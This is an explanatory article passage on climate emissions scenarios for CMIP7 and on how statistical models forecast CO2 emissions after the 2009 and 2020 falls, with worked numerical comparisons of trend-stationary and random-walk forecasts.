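*Updated IPCC-assessed emissions scenarios cannot limit warming to 1.5°C* harmonises the IPCC's scenarios to successive start years from 2014 to 2024 and finds that the updated scenarios no longer meet the 1.5°C limit. Replacing projected cuts with the higher emissions that occurred adds CO2 to the total, even if every later cut goes ahead as planned.

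### The new scenarios for CMIP7

The next round, CMIP7, has seven main scenarios, which climate modellers planned to start running in spring 2026. They range from "Very Low", which is designed to exceed 1.5°C of warming as little as possible and return to that level by 2100, to "High", in which governments abandon climate policies. In "Medium", governments keep the policies of 2025 in place.

Van Vuuren and colleagues expect the set to cover warming of about 1.5°C to almost 3.5°C by 2100, a narrower range than in CMIP6. Cheaper renewable power and new policies have made the old highest scenario implausible, and many of the old low ones are ruled out because emissions have not been cut deeply since 2020.

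The scenarios start from observed emissions in 2023, so the fall of 2020 and the recovery are part of the historical record and no longer distort the starting level. The designers would have preferred a later base year, but they did not yet have data for every pollutant. They asked each modelling team to stay close to current trends for 2024 and 2025, and the different storylines begin in 2026.

Kikstra, Högner and colleagues (2026) explain in *CMIP7-ScenarioMIP emissions set and probabilistic climate outcomes* that harmonisation matters more in CMIP7 than it did in CMIP6. Most climate models in CMIP6 received a ready-made path for atmospheric CO2 concentrations. Most CMIP7 runs will instead calculate concentrations from emissions, so an error in the emissions data will affect the results more directly.

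### Whether emissions are running above the new paths

In December 2026, the commentator Ryan Katz-Rosene wrote in *Humanity on track to emit more CO2 in 2026 than ever before* that emissions were already above all the main CMIP7 scenarios, including "High". Katz-Rosene based this on a chart from the Global Carbon Project and called the margins "razor thin".

The protocol from Van Vuuren and colleagues neither confirms nor refutes the claim, because its chart of future emissions covers all greenhouse gases and uses stylised curves that the final model results were meant to replace. A firm test would require the final CO2 values for each scenario and observations with the same coverage.

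The claim is plausible. Together, the Global Carbon Project's growth rates for 2024, 2025 and 2026 imply that fossil CO2 emissions in 2026 are about 1.7%, or 0.6 Gt, above their 2023 level. If the modelling teams projected slower growth, observed emissions would now be above their projected paths.

A data revision could have a similar effect. The 2026 edition of the Global Carbon Budget added 0.3 Gt a year to past fossil totals. If the scenarios start from older data, this revision could put observations above the scenario paths even if emissions had grown as projected. Estimates of land-use emissions, which Katz-Rosene includes when he calls 2026 a record year, are even more uncertain.

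Even if the claim is correct, it doesn't mean the world is following the "High" scenario. Van Vuuren and colleagues expected the paths to stay close together until 2030, and Katz-Rosene notes that emissions are about as near to "Low-to-Negative" as to "High". None of the seven paths was designed to include the 2026 oil shock, so a small mismatch this year is weak evidence about the 2030s.

Among the older scenarios, Katz-Rosene finds that emissions are closest to SSP2-4.5, the one that CovidMIP used to represent a world without the pandemic.

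## Forecasting through a dip: both shocks worked through with numbers

When a forecast uses only past emissions, the choice of equation determines how much of a fall is expected to last. One standard model treats the whole fall as temporary, while another treats all of it as permanent. The first model gave the better forecast for the first two years after both shocks. After the 2009 fall, however, its forecasts for later years were badly wrong, mainly because it assumed too much growth.

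### Two equations for the same history

Both models use the natural logarithm of emissions, written ln E. Steady percentage growth then becomes a straight line, and a difference of 0.01 is about 1%.

The first model is trend-stationary:

ln E(t) = a + g × t + u(t), where u(t) = φ × u(t−1) + ε(t)

Here a is the starting level, g is the growth rate, and u is the gap between emissions and the trend line. ε is the new shock each year, and φ (phi) is the share of last year's gap that carries over. If φ is 0.5, a 4% shortfall shrinks to 2% after one year and to 0.25% after four. If φ is below 1, the forecast returns to the old trend line, as in a temporary dip.

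The second model is a random walk with drift:

ln E(t) = ln E(t−1) + g + ε(t)

Each year's change starts from the previous year's level, so emissions have no fixed trend line to return to. A 4% shortfall stays at 4% unless later shocks offset it. This is the first model with φ set to 1, and its forecast after a fall is a level shift.

A compromise is the "random walk plus noise" model, which splits every surprise into a lasting part and a passing part. After a fall in emissions, the forecaster lowers the forecast by K times the surprise, where K lies between 0 and 1 and depends on how much of past surprises lasted. If emissions come in 6% below expectations and K is 0.7, the forecast drops by 4.2%. But K is based on average experience, so it is the same for a lockdown as for any other bad year.

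### Unit-root tests

A series has a unit root if φ equals 1. The usual check is the Dickey–Fuller test, which tests for a pull back towards the trend, meaning that emissions tend to grow faster after a year below the line and more slowly after a year above it. The default assumption is that there is no pull, and the test rejects it only if the evidence is strong.

Failing to reject a unit root is therefore weak evidence that shocks are permanent. With about sixty annual observations, the test can rarely distinguish a φ of 0.9 from a φ of 1, even though a φ of 0.9 means that about two-thirds of a shock disappears within ten years.

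In *A Regression-Based Approach to the CO2 Airborne Fraction*, Bennedsen, Hillebrand and Koopman (2023) ran three versions of the unit-root test on global CO2 emissions from 1959 to 2022, including land-use change and measured in tonnes rather than logarithms. None came close to rejecting a unit root, so the paper describes emissions as a random walk that drifts upwards by 0.104 GtC (about 0.38 GtCO2) a year.

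They also found no significant correlation between one year's change in emissions and the next year's, so a weak year does not predict a strong one. Emissions rebounded strongly in 2010 and 2021, but the fossil series from Friedlingstein and colleagues suggests that such rebounds are not the rule. Fossil emissions fell in 11 of the years from 1960 to 2023, and rose by an average of 0.125 GtC a year between 1959 and 2024. After five of the 11 falls, the next year's rise was above that average. After the other six, emissions rose by less than the average or fell again, as they did in the early 1980s.

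A random-walk-plus-noise model fitted to such data would have a K close to 1, because the data show few of the falls followed by rebounds that passing shocks would produce. The model would therefore have carried nearly all of the 2020 fall forward into its forecasts.

The yearly surprises also fail a test for the normal distribution, which matters for forecast ranges. In the fossil series, growth varied by about 1 percentage point around its average between 2014 and 2019, then was 6 points below that average in 2020. Under a normal distribution with that spread, such a year would practically never occur.

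Results for single countries are more mixed. *Cointegrating Polynomial Regressions with Power Law Trends* (2020) reports tests on national CO2 series that allow for a linear trend. Among eight rich countries, the Dickey–Fuller test rejects a unit root at the 5% level only for Germany. A more sensitive variant rejects it for Finland but not for Germany. When two reasonable tests give different results for the same country, a forecaster should not use either to decide how to treat a recession.

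### Perron's objection

In 1989 Pierre Perron published *The Great Crash, the Oil Price Shock and the Unit Root Hypothesis*, which explained why unit-root tests can mislead. Earlier researchers had tested a set of long-run US economic series and failed to reject a unit root in nearly all of them. Perron treated the crash of 1929 and the oil shock of 1973 as rare changes to the trend itself. When he allowed the level to drop after 1929 and growth to slow after 1973, he could reject a unit root for most of the series. After ordinary shocks, those series returned to a trend line with a break in it.

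Suppose emissions grow 3% a year for twenty years and then 1% a year for another twenty, with no shocks. A straight line fitted to the logarithm of emissions over all forty years is too high at both ends and too low in the middle. These gaps last for a decade or more, so the test treats them as shocks that do not fade, even though the only change was in the growth rate.

Global fossil emissions have had several such changes. They grew 4.8% a year from 1959 to 1973, 1.5% from 1973 to 2000, 2.5% from 2000 to 2013 and 0.8% from 2013 to 2024. A test that allows only one straight trend would have trouble rejecting a unit root in this series even if every other shock had faded within a year or two.

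The objection also has a weakness, because those four periods were chosen after looking at the data. With enough breaks, a trend line can closely fit any random walk. Perron treated his break dates as known in advance, and later researchers found weaker evidence against unit roots when they estimated the dates from the data.

Testing every year in turn avoids the need to choose a break date. *Is there evidence of a trend in the CO2 airborne fraction?* (2022) uses a random-walk-plus-noise model to do this for the share of emitted CO2 that stays in the air. It finds little sign of a break in two data sets and strong evidence of one around 1988–1991 in a third. The data sets differ in their estimates of land-use emissions, so whether the test finds a break depends on the choice of data.

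The tests are therefore of little help to a forecaster in 2009 or 2020. Their results are consistent both with permanent shocks and with temporary shocks around a trend whose slope changes every decade or two.

### How the carbon-budget models handle emissions

In *The Global Carbon Budget as a cointegrated system*, Bennedsen, Hillebrand and Nielsen (2024) modelled emissions together with atmospheric CO2 and the uptake by land and oceans. All four series trend upwards, and according to the statistical tests, their lasting movements all come from emissions. In this model, a permanent change in emissions permanently changes the path of the other three.

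Their equation for emissions is slightly more flexible than a plain random walk, because part of each surprise can carry over into the following year's change:

E(t) = E(t−1) + d + x(t), where x(t) = φ × x(t−1) + ε(t)

Here d is the average yearly rise, and a shock of 1 tonne eventually changes emissions by 1 ÷ (1 − φ) tonnes. If φ is negative, the model predicts a partial rebound after a fall, but never a complete one. With φ at −0.3, about 77% of the fall would remain. Because φ must stay above −1, more than half of any fall would remain.

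For projections, the researchers took future emissions from the scenarios that climate modellers use instead of extending this random walk for decades. They then used the model to calculate how much CO2 would stay in the air.

In an earlier model, presented in Bennedsen, Hillebrand and Koopman's (2023) *A multivariate dynamic statistical model of the global carbon budget 1959-2020*, emissions depend on world GDP. The model produces short-term forecasts by itself but needs assumptions about future GDP for long-term projections, according to a conference summary, *A statistical model of the global carbon budget* (Bennedsen, Hillebrand and Koopman, 2020). That is sensible, but the forecaster must then decide how much of the lost GDP will come back.

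### Dummies for a known shock

A forecaster who knows why emissions fell can add that knowledge with a dummy variable, a column of zeros and ones that marks the affected years. For the pandemic, the two basic types look like this:

| | 2018 | 2019 | 2020 | 2021 | 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pulse (temporary dip) | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Step (level shift) | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The trend equation then becomes:

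ln E(t) = a + g × t + p × Pulse(t) + s × Step(t) + u(t)

The estimate of p is the part of the fall that lasted one year, and the estimate of s is the part that remained. At the end of 2020 the two columns are still identical, so no calculation can separate p from s, and the forecaster has to choose between them using other evidence, such as the cause of the fall. One more year of data helps a great deal. Measured against a 0.9% trend, the shortfall was about 6% in 2020 and a little over 2% in 2021, so roughly 4 points would belong to the pulse and 2 to the step.

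Forecasters can easily misuse a dummy when the equation describes growth instead of the level. In a random walk, a dummy for 2020 alone removes the bad year from the estimate of average growth, but it represents the drop as a level shift, so the forecast still starts from the low 2020 level. To represent a temporary dip, the forecaster also has to add an equal and opposite rebound in 2021.

Leaving 2020 in can be worse. Emissions grew 0.9% a year from 2014 to 2019, but extending this short window to include the abnormal year 2020 turns that growth into a decline of 0.1% a year. A random walk that used the second rate would have forecast 9.54 GtC for 2024, 9% below the actual figure.

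### Forecasting from 2009

The worked examples use emissions from the 2025 edition of the budget, in billions of tonnes of carbon (GtC), before subtracting the CO2 that concrete reabsorbs. Emissions grew 2.9% a year from 2000 to 2008, when they reached 8.75 GtC, and fell to 8.60 GtC in 2009.

The random walk starts from the 2009 figure and adds 2.9% a year. For 2011 that gives:

8.60 × 1.029 × 1.029 = 9.11 GtC

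The return to trend ignores the fall and adds three years of growth to the 2008 figure:

8.75 × 1.029 × 1.029 × 1.029 = 9.53 GtC

This second forecast is the trend-stationary model once the gap has faded completely. Percentages in the next table are errors relative to actual emissions.

| GtC | 2010 | 2011 | 2013 | 2016 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Actual | 9.09 | 9.41 | 9.63 | 9.66 |
| Random walk from 2009 | 8.85 (−2.7%) | 9.11 (−3.2%) | 9.64 (+0.1%) | 10.50 (+8.7%) |
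| Return to trend | 9.26 (+1.8%) | 9.53 (+1.3%) | 10.09 (+4.8%) | 10.99 (+13.8%) |

In 2011 the return-to-trend forecast was clearly better, since more than two-thirds of the gap had closed. By 2013 the random-walk forecast was almost exactly right, but only because it had started too low and grown too fast, and the two errors cancelled.

By 2016 both forecasts were much too high. Actual emissions grew only 0.5% a year between 2011 and 2016, largely because of China's slowdown, while growth in both models stayed at 2.9% a year. About nine-tenths of the return-to-trend forecast's error for 2016 built up after 2011, when the recession's effect on the world total had mostly passed.

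A longer history would have given a lower growth rate of 1.9% a year, the rate from 1990 to 2008. With that rate, the return-to-trend forecast is 1.6% too low for 2011 and 5.5% too high for 2016, while the random-walk forecast is 5.0% too low for 2011 and 1.8% too high for 2016. In 2009, though, a forecaster had little reason to prefer the 1990s, when the Soviet collapse had held emissions down, to the eight most recent years.

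### Forecasting from 2020

Emissions were 10.12 GtC in 2019 and 9.60 GtC in 2020. The next table applies the 2014–2019 growth rate of 0.9% in the same two ways.

| GtC | 2021 | 2022 | 2024 | 2026 (projected) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Actual | 10.06 | 10.24 | 10.53 | about 10.59 |
| Random walk from 2020 | 9.68 (−3.8%) | 9.77 (−4.6%) | 9.94 (−5.6%) | 10.12 (−4.4%) |
| Return to trend | 10.30 (+2.4%) | 10.40 (+1.5%) | 10.58 (+0.5%) | 10.78 (+1.8%) |

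The return to trend was the better forecast in every year, and it improved until 2024. Even in 2024, its 5.6% error was slightly larger than the entire fall in 2020. The random walk got worse because it could not represent emissions catching up.

The figure for 2026 comes from chaining growth rates, because levels from different editions can't be mixed. *Global Carbon Budget 2026* reports growth of 1.2% in 2025 and projects a fall of 0.4% in 2026. If the 2025 figure includes the Project's usual leap-day correction, uncorrected growth was about 0.9%.

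On these figures, the return-to-trend forecast was only about 0.5% too high in 2025. The error grew to 1.8% in 2026, the year of the oil shock. Given the Global Carbon Project's range for 2026, the error could be between 0.7% and 2.9%.

### Choosing the years for the trend

An accurate forecast for 2024 depends on choosing a good growth rate. The Global Carbon Project's *Key Targets 2025* puts average growth at around 3% a year during the 2000s and 0.8% over the last decade, but growth was uneven within the 2010s. Emissions surged in 2011, were nearly flat from 2014 to 2016, and then grew again.

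The next table shows how far the pre-pandemic trend lies above actual emissions for three growth rates, each calculated from a different range of years. All three trends start from the actual 2019 level. The last column gives the error of a random walk that starts from 2020 and uses the same growth rate.

| Years used | Growth per year | 2020 | 2021 | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | Random walk, 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
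| 2014–2019 | 0.9% | 6.4% | 2.4% | 1.5% | 0.9% | 0.5% | −5.6% |
| 2010–2019 | 1.2% | 6.7% | 3.0% | 2.4% | 2.1% | 2.0% | −4.5% |
| 2016–2019 | 1.6% | 7.1% | 3.8% | 3.6% | 3.6% | 3.9% | −3.1% |

The emissions are the same in every row, but the pandemic's apparent effect depends on the set of years used. With the first set, the pandemic looks like a textbook temporary dip. The gap shrinks by roughly half each year (a φ of about 0.5) and has nearly gone by 2024. With the third set, emissions recover about half of the loss in 2021 and none after that, which looks like a partial level shift.

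The assumed growth rate even determines which model is more accurate. At 1.6%, the random walk missed the 2024 outcome by 3.1%, and the return to trend missed it by 3.9%.

The 2024 gap ranges from about 0.2 to 1.5 Gt of CO2. An analyst could defend any figure in that range as an estimate of how much the pandemic permanently reduced yearly emissions.

The fitting method also affects the results. These growth rates use only the first and last year of each window. A regression line through all the years gives 2024 gaps of 0.6%, 0.3% and 4.4%, in the same order as the table. The 2010–2019 gap drops from 2.0% to 0.3% because the end-to-end calculation gives full weight to the low 2010 value, which makes its trend steeper than the regression line.

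The 5% uncertainty in the level of emissions largely cancels out of this comparison, but uncertainty about the trend doesn't.

### When the growth rate matters more than the dip

The two forecasts stay the same percentage apart, equal to the shortfall from trend in the year emissions fell, which was about 4.5% in 2009 and 6% in 2020. An error in the growth rate starts at zero and adds up every year. If the annual growth rate is wrong by 1 percentage point, the accumulated error equals the gap between the forecasts after about four and a half years for the 2009 dip and six years for the 2020 dip.

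When forecasting emissions one to three years ahead, the choice of how to treat the dip usually affects the forecast most, but over ten or twenty years it matters much less than the growth rate. The 2020 case looks like an exception only because the 0.9% growth rate happened to be close to the growth that followed.

The same comparison for 2026 gives a shorter period. Emissions fell about 0.4% when the pace of the past decade would have added 0.8%, so the forecasts differ by about 1.2%. A growth error of half a percentage point a year would exceed that difference in less than three years.

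Forecast ranges show the same thing. For a random walk whose growth rate comes from n past years, the variance of the forecast h years ahead is:

σ² × h + σ² × h² ÷ n

The first term covers new shocks, with σ as their typical size, and the second covers possible error in the estimated growth rate. The two terms are equal when h equals n. If growth is estimated from eight years of data, error in the growth rate therefore adds more uncertainty than new shocks do to forecasts more than eight years ahead.

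In the 2000–2008 data, σ is about 1.3 percentage points. For 2016, seven years after the fall, new shocks contribute an error of about 3.5% and the uncertain growth rate contributes another 3.3%. Together they give a combined error of 4.8%. The random walk's actual error of 8.7% is less than twice that, so it falls within a normal 95% range. A forecaster who treated the 2.9% growth rate as known exactly would have published a range too narrow to include actual emissions.

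Using more years makes the growth rate look more certain, but it also adds decades when emissions grew at quite different rates. The formula treats the true rate as constant, so long histories produce ranges that are too narrow.

### Probabilistic projections to 2100

Some researchers attach probabilities to projections for the whole century; the best-known example is *Less than 2 °C warming by 2100 unlikely* by Raftery, Zimmer, Frierson and colleagues (2017). Raftery and colleagues split each country's emissions into population, GDP per person and CO2 per unit of GDP, estimated from past data how each factor tends to change, and simulated many possible futures. They projected median warming of 3.2°C by 2100 and a 5% chance of staying below 2°C.

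Researchers update these projections by refitting the model to new data. The 2017 version used data up to 2010, so it included both the financial crisis and the rebound. Peiran Liu and Raftery published an update in 2021 with data up to 2015, and the median fell to 2.8°C. The five added years contained no crisis but included the start of the slow growth of the 2010s.

A simple random walk shows how one bad year would affect such a projection. Suppose the model is fitted to fifty years of data, and growth the next year is 6 points below average. Adding that year lowers the projection's starting level by the full 6%, but lowers the estimate of average growth by only a fifty-first of the shortfall, or about 0.12 points a year.

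Over eighty years, that second adjustment reduces forecast emissions by about 9%, more than the dip itself, even though it looks negligible. If the fall came from a lockdown that ended within months, both reductions are mistakes. The errors are largest when a forecaster refits a long-run model at the bottom of a dip, because a rebound in the next year's data would correct most of them. A pulse dummy with the rebound built in would prevent both errors, but only if the fall was in fact temporary.

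A country-level model that also pools information across countries would respond in a more complicated way, especially if it allows poor years for GDP and for CO2 per unit of GDP to offset each other. But it still needs a rule for how much of an unexpected change to carry forward into later years.

### Two cases, judged with hindsight

Two falls are very few observations. A "return to trend" rule was right for the years just after both shocks, but coin flips would also be right both times with a probability of one in four. The same rule would have failed after 1973 and 1979, because global emissions never came near their earlier path.

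As with the IEA's outlooks, the result depends on which year is used to judge the forecasts. After the financial crisis, the return to trend performs best in 2011, and the random walk performs best in 2013 and 2016.

Choosing the growth rate also involves hindsight. The 2014–2019 window gives the smallest error in the end-to-end comparison, but nobody in 2020 could have known that. A forecaster who thought the 2014–2016 standstill in emissions was a temporary effect of China's slowdown might reasonably have used the faster growth that followed.

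Forecasters in 2020 also had different data. *Global Carbon Budget 2020* put emissions growth in 2019 at about 0.1%, while the current figure is 1.0%. Changing only the 2019 growth rate in today's series to that earlier estimate lowers the 2014–2019 growth rate from 0.9% to 0.7% and the 2019 starting point by 0.9%. The return-to-trend forecast for 2024 then moves from 0.5% too high to 1.2% too low.
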